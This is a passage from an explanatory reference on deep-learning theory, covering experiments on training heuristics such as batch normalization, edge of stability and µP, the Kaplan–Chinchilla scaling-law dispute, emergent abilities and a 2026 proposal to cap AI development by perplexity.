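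Newell and others built such programs, including Soar and ACT-R, which set out the steps of thinking explicitly. Newell argued in 1990 that only unified theories could bring psychology's growing number of facts "under intellectual control". Oh and Gobet say these programs laid a strong foundation, but that a comprehensive account "remains elusive", partly because each new kind of experiment typically needs new components. Binz and colleagues had to use 14 separate models to cover most of the experiments in Psych-101.

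In one sense, Centaur is what Newell asked for, a single program for many tasks. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) interprets its creators as offering it as a candidate for a unified theory. But Newell wanted a program whose steps would explain why a person gives a particular answer, and Centaur's steps are hidden among billions of weights, so his complaint still largely holds. Psych-101 removes one practical obstacle by letting psychologists test a proposed theory on 160 experiments in a common format. However, the models that people can read and understand still mostly cover one kind of experiment each.

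## Experiments on the working rules of neural-network training

Researchers can train a small neural network twice in an afternoon and change one thing the second time, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Rahimi and Recht wanted more experiments of this kind, and researchers have now run them on several of the rules that engineers use in training. The results have mostly supported the rules but have given less support to the explanations that came with them.

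### Batch normalization

Engineers usually train a network on small batches of examples, calculating the slope of the loss from one batch at each step. Batch normalization rescales each unit's values so that, over each batch, they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a batch of four images gives one unit the values 2, 2, 6 and 6. Their average is 4 and their standard deviation is 2, so the rescaled values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Two extra weights then let training stretch or shift these values if that helps.

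Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the technique in 2015 and proposed a reason why it worked. Each layer learns from the output of earlier layers, which are also learning, so its inputs keep changing. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and thought it slowed training. Normalization seems to prevent it. If the earlier layers change and the four images now give 12, 12, 16 and 16, the rescaled values are still −1, −1, 1 and 1. By 2018 most deep networks used the technique by default, and the reduction of internal covariate shift was the most widely accepted explanation for its success.

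In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation that batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained a standard image network without batch normalization, with it, and with it plus random noise. They added the noise after the normalization and changed its average and spread at every step, which made the next layer's inputs less stable than in the network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized one, and much better than the one without normalization. When they added the same noise to the network without normalization, it failed to train at all.

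"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" also used a measure of internal covariate shift more closely tied to learning, which was how much a layer's gradient changed after the earlier layers were updated. Batch normalization often made this change larger. In one simplified 25-layer network, the shift was almost zero without normalization. With normalization, the gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated, yet the network learned far better.

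Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother, so that the slope at one point remains a good guide further along and training can take longer steps. They measured this effect and proved it under certain conditions. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) describes the effect as proven only in certain situations, such as when batches aren't too large. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) explores whether the technique may also help by letting training adjust the length and direction of the weights separately.

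The original explanation was therefore wrong or at least seriously incomplete, but nobody had to stop using batch normalization. As with Carnot's caloric, a doubtful theory had led to something that worked. The theory could still have misled designers, because it gave them little reason to try ways of rescaling that don't stabilise a layer's inputs. Santurkar and colleagues tried some of these and found that they worked about as well as batch normalization.

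### Networks that memorise random labels

Another experiment undermined a much older warning from statisticians that models with too many adjustable numbers overfit, as the more complicated curves did with London's temperatures. Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples, yet they do well on new cases. The usual explanation was that either the network's design or regularization (measures that discourage complicated fits) prevented overfitting.

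Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, checked how far networks really were held back. The team, which included Recht, took a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes and replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might count as a truck. The pictures then contained nothing that could help anyone predict the label of a new one. The researchers kept the training settings the same and got these results without regularization:

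| Network | Weights | Random labels fitted | New pictures correct after training on real labels | New pictures correct after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 86% | 10% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 76% | 10% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52% | 10% |

Guessing would get 10 per cent of the labels right, but all three networks could memorise the random labels almost perfectly, and doing so took only a little longer than learning the real ones. A larger network fitted 95 per cent of the labels when the researchers randomised more than a million of them across 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted pictures made of pure noise.

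Classical theory gives a limit of roughly this form:

error on new cases ≤ error on known cases + a term for the model's capacity

Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is essentially how well a model can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to 1, the maximum, so the theory sets no limit on their error rate below 100 per cent. The theorem is still true, but it can't explain the 86 per cent test accuracy. Neither can anything else that depends only on the network and the training method, because those were the same when Inception was trained on random labels and scored 10 per cent.

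Regularization didn't explain why the network did well on new pictures either. Inception got 89 per cent of them right with two common kinds of regularization, and still got 86 per cent right without them.

Zhang and colleagues suggested looking at which solution training finds, since many sets of weights can fit the same data. Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which it fits whenever the weights add up to 2. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (10, −8) all fit. Gradient descent that starts from zero raises both weights equally and ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, even though training includes no explicit penalty on large weights. This tendency towards small weights can be proved for simple models of this kind, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't explain why some network designs generalise better than others.

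*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks first trained on random labels sometimes learned a later task with real labels better. In other cases they did worse, because their later layers had become too specialised. It is still an open question why neural networks generalise well when they can fit almost anything, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from this puzzle.

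### Training at the edge of stability

The one-weight network at the start of this reference had a loss of (2w − 6)² and trained successfully at any learning rate below 0.25. The curvature of that loss, which is how fast its slope changes, is 8, and 0.25 is 2/8. In general, if the curvature is fixed, gradient descent is stable only when

learning rate < 2/curvature

A large network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions, and the greatest of these curvatures is called its sharpness. Textbook advice was to keep the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness, and ideally at half that limit. Above the limit, each step overshoots by more than the last.

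Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that networks don't stay below the limit. They calculated the slope from all the training examples at every step, to remove the randomness of small batches, and tracked the sharpness. It rose steadily to 2 divided by the learning rate, then stayed there or just above. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it levelled off near 200. The weights then began to swing from side to side, as textbook theory predicts, and the loss jumped. But the swings didn't grow forever, and over longer periods the loss continued to fall.

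The researchers also cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, and the sharpness immediately began to rise again. This shows that the learning rate had been limiting it. They found the same pattern in a range of network designs, including ones with batch normalization.

Engineers who chose learning rates by trial and error were right to ignore the textbook advice, which would have required many more training steps. In one standard image network, the sharpness would have climbed from 6.3 to about 2,228 if nothing had held it down, so a safe learning rate would have been below 0.0009. Training would then have needed at least 16,622 steps. At a rate of 0.16, far above that limit, training took 329 steps.

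An example with two weights shows how a network can overshoot and recover. The loss is ½ax², and training adjusts both x and a. The curvature in the direction of x is a, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the limit for stable training is 20. Suppose a starts at 21 and x at 1. If a were fixed, x would change sign and grow in size by a tenth at every step. But the slope with respect to a is x²/2, so every step also lowers a, and larger swings lower it faster. After ten steps x has grown to about 1.8 and a has fallen to 19.9, which is below the limit, so the swings start to shrink.

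Real networks also tend to become sharper when the swings are small, so the cycle repeats. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out the general version of this feedback, which textbook analysis had left out because it treated the curvature as constant near each point. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function that behaves the same way and proved why training on it ends with a sharpness just below the limit.

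Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned the idea into numerical predictions. They gave up on following each swing and derived an equation for the average path. In the simplest case, the average path goes downhill along

∇L + ½σ²∇S

where L is the loss, S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The second term pushes the network towards flatter regions, and it grows with the swings. The derivation was informal, but the equation closely predicted the long-run course of training in several practical kinds of network. It also explains how training can make progress while the loss goes up, since the loss along the average path falls all the time.

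Nobody can yet explain why sharpness rises in realistic networks, although theorists have proved that it does in simplified ones. The exact limit applies only when each step uses all the data, and engineers almost never train that way. With small batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, though higher learning rates and smaller batches still keep it lower. Theorists are still working on the basic case, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

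### Matching the learning rate to the batch size

Large batches let engineers spread training over many machines and finish sooner, but a learning rate that suits small batches usually won't suit large ones. By 2017, Alex Krizhevsky and then Priya Goyal and colleagues had found by experiment that the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch size. Under this linear scaling rule, if the batch is four times as large, the learning rate should be too.

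An early theoretical analysis implied a different rule, in which the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large would need a rate only twice as high. The analysis relied on the fact that a slope calculated from a batch is the true slope plus noise, whose variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) write in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* that people wrongly believed for a few years that theory supported this square-root rule for ordinary gradient descent.

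The mistake was to look at one step at a time. A batch four times as large goes through the same data in a quarter as many steps, so the comparison should cover the whole of training. Over many steps, the distance that a steady slope carries the weights is proportional to

steps × learning rate

and the variance that the noise adds is proportional to

steps × (learning rate)²/batch size

The linear rule raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. If the batch is four times larger, a pass through the data takes a quarter of the steps, and quadrupling the learning rate keeps both the drift of the weights and their random jitter the same. If the learning rate is only doubled, the weights travel half as far. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues derived the rule by using a stochastic differential equation to treat training as a continuous drift with random jitter.

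Adam, the method in Rahimi's rounding example, needs a different rule. It divides each slope by that slope's recent typical size. When noise makes up most of the slope, a batch four times as large halves this typical size, so Adam's steps in the true direction become twice as long without any change in the learning rate. Malladi and colleagues showed that the square-root rule is the right one here. The table compares the rules for a batch four times as large and the same amount of data, with the original training run as 1:

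| Method and rule | Learning rate | Steps | Distance travelled | Variance from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, linear rule | 4 | ¼ | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary, square-root rule | 2 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Adam, linear rule | 4 | ¼ | 2 | 4 |
| Adam, square-root rule | 2 | ¼ | 1 | 1 |

Adam's running average also needs adjusting. With β at 0.999, it covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. If training takes a quarter as many steps, the average should cover 250, so β should fall to 0.996. Malladi and colleagues tested their rules on image and language networks, and the results supported them. Another team had already found a square-root rule by experiment for a method related to Adam, so theory had again followed practice. But this time the theory explained why two similar methods need different rules, which an engineer who knew only the linear rule would have had no reason to expect.

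The derivation assumes that noise is large compared with the true slope, so the rules should fail for very large batches, which have little noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that when the noise vanishes, the continuous model becomes a smooth downhill path, which real training leaves once it reaches the edge of stability. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) adds that a rule can leave the equation unchanged and still alter the course of training by changing the starting conditions. The right rule also depends on what one wants to preserve. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of rules, and only one end of the family matches the square-root rule.

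None of this helps anyone decide how large a batch to use. Simon and colleagues describe a simple model of that choice, which Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. Larger batches save steps but use more examples in total, and the trade-off follows

(steps/fewest possible steps − 1) × (examples/fewest possible examples − 1) = 1

A training run that takes twice the minimum number of steps needs twice the minimum number of examples, while one that takes only 10 per cent more than the minimum number of steps needs eleven times the minimum number of examples. The best batch size therefore depends on how much time and computing are worth to the developer, which no theory of learning can determine.

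### Tuning a small model to train a large one

A developer can't try fifty learning rates on a model that costs millions to train, and settings tuned on a small model often fail on a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) increased the width of a simple image network (the number of units in each layer) from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten, and the small network's best rate gave terrible results in the large one.

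Each unit in a network adds up contributions from all the units in the layer before it. Before training, the weights are random and the contributions partly cancel, so the total for n units is typically about √n times the size of one contribution. Training pushes many contributions in the same direction, and these changes add up to about n times the size of one. Widening a layer from 256 to 4,096 units therefore multiplies the random total by 4 and the learned change by 16. Engineers usually shrink the starting weights to keep the random total steady, but don't adjust for the learned change.

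Maximal update parameterization, or µP, addresses this by scaling each kind of layer separately. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would leave the layer that turns words into numbers hardly learning, because that layer has the same number of inputs however wide the network is and doesn't need a lower rate. With Adam, a network 16 times as wide gets one-sixteenth the learning rate for the weights between its inner layers and keeps the same rate for its input weights. Yang and Edward Hu had derived these proportions by working out what happens as the width goes to infinity. With µP, the best learning rate for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192.

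The largest test used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, with 6.7 billion weights. Yang and colleagues reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million weights, and searched for good settings on this small model. They then copied the settings to the full model without tuning it. The search used 7 per cent as much computing as the full training run. The resulting model did better overall than OpenAI's published model of the same size and about as well as one twice as large.

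Yang and colleagues reported flaws in their comparison. They retrained the original model with its old settings to rule out differences in the software, but discovered that they had given it a different attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates words to one another. Training the new model had also repeatedly failed because of numerical problems, so they used more precise arithmetic for it than for the old one, and they lacked the resources to repeat the old run to match. Either difference may have contributed to the new model's lower loss, 1.98 against 2.03. The new model did worse on one test of predicting the last word of a passage, with 75 per cent correct against 77.

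Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a smaller experiment on translation, running the whole search 25 times for each method with equal computing budgets. Copying settings the ordinary way from a model a quarter as wide made training fail completely. With µP, the copied settings gave a typical score of 35.3 on a standard measure of translation quality, slightly better than the 35.0 from tuning the full model directly.

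In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon compares µP to testing a small model of a bridge. The test is informative only if the builder knows how strength changes with size, since an ant can carry many times its own weight and a person can't. Durand's tests of model propellers depended on the same kind of knowledge.

However, Yang and colleagues had theoretical grounds only for copying settings between networks of different widths. They relied on experiments to support copying them between networks of different depths, batch sizes or training times. Regularization settings don't transfer well, and the best size for the starting weights doesn't carry over reliably to a deeper network. The theory also doesn't explain why the method is useful. It implies that the best settings stop changing once a network is wide enough, but µP saves money only if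 this happens while wider networks still perform better, since otherwise nobody would need the large model. This does happen, but Yang and colleagues left the reason to future work. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few simple statistics of the network settle down early and largely determine the best settings, which would partly explain it.

### Learning mechanics

Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve colleagues believe that results like these are the beginnings of a science, which they call learning mechanics in their April 2026 paper. They want a theory that predicts averages over many weights, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

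They offer five kinds of evidence. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. In one with no nonlinear parts, the strength u that the network gives to some pattern in the data grows, in the simplest case, at the rate

2u(s − u)

where s is the pattern's true strength. If two patterns have strengths of 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the network has half learned the strong one after 1.3 units of time and the weak one only after 3.5. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple things before complicated ones, though nobody has a general solution for them.

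Networks also become simpler to analyse as their width goes to infinity. The scaling of the last layer determines whether such a network is "lazy", with inner weights that barely move, or "rich", developing new internal features. µP comes from the rich case. Another kind of evidence is simple empirical laws, such as the edge of stability and the scaling laws, although nobody can yet derive the scaling laws' exponents in realistic cases. The successes with learning rates, batch sizes and width are a fourth kind. Finally, different networks often learn similar things. Two image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. Researchers have also found that language models and image models represent things more similarly as they improve, although a 2026 study found that this depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

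These kinds of evidence aren't equally strong. The work on learning rates and width includes predictions that could have failed but mostly held. Similarity between networks suggests there is something to explain, but doesn't explain it. The solvable networks leave out much of what makes real ones useful. The paper's authors include Jeremy Cohen, who led the work on the edge of stability, so they are partly judging their own results.

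Simon and colleagues answer several objections. One is that decades of effort should have produced a theory by now. They reply that deep learning's success is recent, experiments are quick, and major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This is reasonable, but it would have been equally reasonable in any field that later failed. Another objection is that the theory is too primitive for large language models. They reply that partial theories, such as µP, already help people build these models. A third is that the real mystery lies in the data, because learning works only if the world has suitable regularities, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. They agree that a theory of data is necessary and include it in their programme.

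Another objection is that AI will explain itself before people can. One reply is that AI working alone is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly, and that human experts can be expected to remain involved. This forecast looks less safe than the replies to other objections, because AI systems now solve research problems in mathematics. A second reply, which doesn't depend on the forecast, is that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can understand, whether people or AI discover it.

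The reviewers of *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* liked the paper, but not all of them accepted its title. One thought it made a better case that some theory will exist than that the theory will be broad or useful. In this reviewer's view, the research has mostly explained facts that people already knew, and engineers could have found µP by experiment or with much simpler mathematics. The reviewer had also heard from engineers that such theories hadn't helped them with language models. But Jamie Simon told Imbue that developers used µP heavily in the GPT-4 and GPT-5 period, and that it has become part of how people think about scaling up. Companies seldom publish their training methods, so outsiders can't easily check either account.

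Even if learning mechanics succeeded completely, it would leave a lot unexplained. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. Learning mechanics might predict how fast a network learns and how sharp its loss becomes without explaining how the network answers a medical question.

The programme does state a belief that evidence could overturn. Many theorists assume that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, and that its finite size saves money but worsens its performance. A general benefit of finite size that couldn't be had any other way would disprove this assumption. Simon and colleagues also list ten open problems they expect to be solved within about a decade, including how to predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance and why some training methods work better than others.

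### From small networks to the largest

Most of these experiments used networks that are tiny by current standards. The networks in the random-label table have fewer than 2 million weights, while Simon and colleagues note that modern systems regularly have hundreds of billions. Cohen's group did many of its 2021 tests on 5,000 small pictures. Small networks made it possible to repeat runs and change one thing at a time, and they are good enough for refuting a general claim. For example, one network that trains well with unstable inputs shows that stable inputs aren't necessary.

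Claims about larger networks are harder to support, because a pattern seen in smaller ones can break. Yang and colleagues found that, with ordinary scaling and a low learning rate, wider networks did better than narrower ones only until the width reached 2,048. A researcher who had stopped at 1,024 would have seen no exception and wrongly concluded that the pattern continued. With µP the pattern held up to a width of 32,768, but those networks had only four layers and the team had the resources for only one run of each.

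The edge of stability may also depend on network size. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less in wider networks and on easier tasks. It still rose enormously in the standard image networks they tested, but those results don't show how much the edge of stability matters in a language model thousands of times larger that trains on small batches.

Theory can help with this step, as it did when µP predicted how learning rates should change with width, but only for effects the theory includes. µP covers the effects of width but not rounding errors, and numerical problems disrupted the 6.7-billion-weight run. Developers can seldom afford to train the largest models a second time to find out which of several changes made the difference. To predict how such a model will turn out, they usually fit a curve to the losses of smaller models and extend it.

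## Scaling laws as predictions without an explanation

The curves that developers extend are the scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing used to train it. Companies use these laws to plan their most expensive training runs, although nobody is sure why they hold. A language model's loss, like Centaur's score, is the average of −ln p, where p is here the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next.

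### Fitting the curve and planning a run

The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what people will write. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little text.

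Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights and recorded each model's loss. They then fitted the formula's five constants to those losses and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these exponents, halving the penalty for size requires about 7.7 times as many weights, and halving the penalty for data requires about 12 times as much text.

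To plan a run, a developer also needs to know how much computation it will take. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed compute budget fixes the product of N and D, and a larger model must be trained on less text. The developer uses the formula to predict the loss for different ways of dividing the budget and picks the one with the lowest predicted loss.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99, of which 0.25 comes from limited text and only 0.05 from limited size. DeepMind should therefore have trained a smaller model on more text. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about the same computing, and its predicted loss is 1.94.

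### How the first scaling law went wrong

DeepMind had built Gopher that way because the accepted scaling law favoured large models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that loss fell along remarkably smooth curves, some of which covered a more than ten-millionfold range. They calculated that the best model size grows as the computing budget to the power 0.73. Hoffmann's team found a power of about 0.5. For a developer with a thousand times more computing, the two results lead to very different plans:

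| | Model size | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 155 times larger | 6.5 times more |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 32 times larger | 32 times more |

Hoffmann's team tested their version by training the 70-billion-weight model, which they named Chinchilla. It beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried. On a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it got 67.6 per cent right and Gopher got 60 per cent. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

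The error came from how the researchers counted the weights in their smallest models and trained them, so checking how smooth the 2020 curves were could not have revealed it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, 2024) traced much of the error to Kaplan's decision to leave out the embeddings, the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Embeddings make up most of a small model's weights but only a small share of a large one's. A network 128 units wide with 4 layers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 6.4 million embedding weights and only about 0.8 million others. If it becomes eight times as wide and eight times as deep, its total number of weights grows 63-fold, but the number excluding embeddings grows 512-fold. Someone who counts only the latter will think the best model size grows much faster than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated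 Hoffmann's study with small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result by experiment and then corrected three problems one at a time. Kaplan's team had ignored the computing done by the network's last layer. They had also raised the learning rate too slowly at the start, so that small models spent much of their short training at rates that were too low, and they hadn't adjusted other settings to each model's size. After all three corrections, the exponent agreed with Hoffmann's. Hoffmann's team had instead blamed the way Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate later in training, but Porian and colleagues found that changing this was not essential to getting Hoffmann's exponent. Hoffmann's team had therefore corrected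 the exponent without knowing why Kaplan's was wrong.

Careful experiments were enough to sort this out, as Rahimi and Recht would have hoped. But it took four years, and in the meantime several companies built models too large for their training text. Newton's theory requires the exponents in Kepler's third law to be exactly 2 and 3, but nobody had a theory that could show 0.73 was wrong.

### Explanations from the structure of text

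Simon and colleagues consider predicting these exponents from first principles the decisive test of any theory of scaling laws, and no theory yet passes it across realistic settings. Most attempts start from the data. Suppose language involves many separate skills, a model learns the most common ones first, and the k-th most common skill matters in proportion to 1/k². After the model has learned the first n skills, the total importance of the rest is about 1/n. Learning ten times as many skills therefore leaves a tenth as much error, which is a power law. If importance fell off more slowly, the exponent would be smaller.

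This explains why a power law might appear, but it gives no exponent until someone measures how the skills are distributed. It also suggests how the law could end. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney et al., 2022) describes a simplified case in which the loss follows a power law because the data follow one. The pattern in the data extends only so far, and when it ends, the loss stops improving.

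Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, were the first to predict exponents for language models from measurements of real text. They asked how far back a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens gets weaker the further apart they are, roughly as n^(−β) for tokens n places apart. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces spurious correlations of about 1/√D. A model can detect the real ones only while they are stronger than that, which means out to a distance of about

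n* = D^(1/(2β))

Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, and the avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). Putting n* in place of n gives

avoidable loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of AI-generated short stories, the team measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, so the exponent should be 0.325/1.76, or 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265 and β was 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141. With ten times as much text, a model trained on the stories should be able to use context from 3.7 times as far back. Its avoidable loss should fall by 35 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for a model trained on Wikipedia. The networks that the team trained matched both exponents within the margins of error, without any adjustment to make them fit.

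That is a prediction of the kind Simon and colleagues ask for, though over a limited range. It applies when the amount of text, rather than network size or computing power, is the limit. It assumes that a network quickly learns to use everything within reach, which Cagnetta and colleagues don't expect of shallow networks. They also had to train networks to measure γ, because there are too many possible passages to count directly. Their models could look back a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models handle passages of more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions. Cagnetta and colleagues say they don't know whether the same mechanism operates in those larger models.

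Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) describe first-principles explanations of scaling laws as limited "even in simple settings". Their paper, *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, does derive exact curves for a toy model that predicts each token only from the one before it, and real text matched those curves closely.

### A rival explanation from the design of networks

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the data hardly affect the exponents. They attribute the exponents mainly to softmax, the step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. In their account, as the network grows more confident, softmax shrinks the slope of the loss in a way that makes the avoidable loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. When each step uses new text, time and text grow together, so b is also 1/3.

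Limited width adds an error inversely proportional to width, and limited depth adds one inversely proportional to depth. The number of weights grows as width squared times depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, doubling both gives eight times as many weights and half the error, so the exponent a is 1/3 here too.

Hoffmann's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 are close to this prediction, and a later refit of the same data put b at 0.37. Equal exponents also mean that model size and the amount of text should grow at equal rates when the computing budget increases. If Liu and Gore are right, the best model size grows as the square root of that budget, and someone who knew their theory in 2020 would have rejected the exponent of 0.73.

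Their evidence is weaker than that suggests. They fixed the exponents at the predicted values, fitted the rest of the formula to published losses, and found good agreement. But the formula also fitted well when the exponents were free to vary, so the data are consistent with 1/3 but don't rule out other values. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent in another part of the network, but calls the agreement with language models preliminary.

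The two explanations seem to conflict, since Cagnetta and colleagues measured exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 where Liu and Gore would expect one third for both. But they may apply to different situations, because Cagnetta's networks had little text and plenty of computing power, while Liu and Gore consider a single pass through a huge amount of text. Other researchers' findings don't settle the matter. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), measured exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the network's design, which favours Cagnetta's explanation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that preparing the data differently can change the exponent, and that the power law itself may be an artefact of fitting too restricted a formula.

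The disagreement matters to developers because, if the usual explanation is correct, they will struggle to improve their models once they run out of new text. Liu and Gore think improvement depends mainly on the number of training steps, so a developer with enough good and varied text could continue to make progress by reusing it. Hoffmann's formula can't be used to settle this, because it includes the number of tokens but doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text.

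### From loss to abilities

People use language models for what they can do, rather than for their loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that developers could predict some of a model's abilities but not others. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. It also forecast the share of certain programming problems that GPT-4 would solve. But on a task about judging past decisions, larger models had been doing steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

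Jason Wei and colleagues had collected many such surprises in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On some tasks, including several kinds of arithmetic, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Wei's team called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from those models' results.

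Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will give a correct answer about once in a thousand tries. At 80 per cent per token it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Steady improvement per token therefore produces a sharp rise in the score. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps became smooth curves.

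This explains many jumps well, but it is less reassuring than the word "mirage" suggests. The jump is real for someone who wants a working program or a correct sum, because they need the whole answer. To predict the jump, researchers have to know in advance which smooth quantity to track. Scores on multiple-choice questions are even harder to predict, because they depend on how the model divides its remaining probability among the particular wrong answers listed.

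Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found a closer connection between loss and ability in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Models of different sizes got similar scores when they had the same loss. Even with smoother scoring, though, scores on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold. The researchers could find these thresholds only by training models past them.

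Forecasts have become fairly good for some ordinary benchmarks. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, on eight tasks. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tasks. They missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four, where a model's score also fluctuated a good deal during training. But all eight tests already existed, and no one can make such a forecast for an ability that nobody has thought of testing.

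### Perplexity as a limit on AI

In November 2026 this gap became a policy question. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits to development based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the next token is as hard for the model to predict as a coin toss. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for such limits and suggested perplexity as the measure, though Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) pointed out that they gave no number, deadline or referee.

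Pachocki also published the log-perplexity (the loss) of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He argues for the measure because it has stayed informative while one benchmark after another became too easy. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier values.

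That is a serious problem for a limit. A company can use a scaling law to estimate how much computing will bring a model to a loss of 0.70, but not what the model will be able to do at that loss. Even the size of the improvement from 0.76 to 0.70 is uncertain, because nobody knows the floor, the E in Hoffmann's formula, for OpenAI's code. The improvement removes more than a third of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only about an eighth if it is 0.30.

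The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures but doubted that they show lower loss causing the mathematical results, since nearly everything about these models improves over time. He also noted that losses are hard to compare between companies, because the loss is an average per token and companies cut text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 225, the one that cuts it into 250 tokens scores 0.9 and the one that cuts it into 200 scores 1.125. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's, at 0.819, only because it used the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test.

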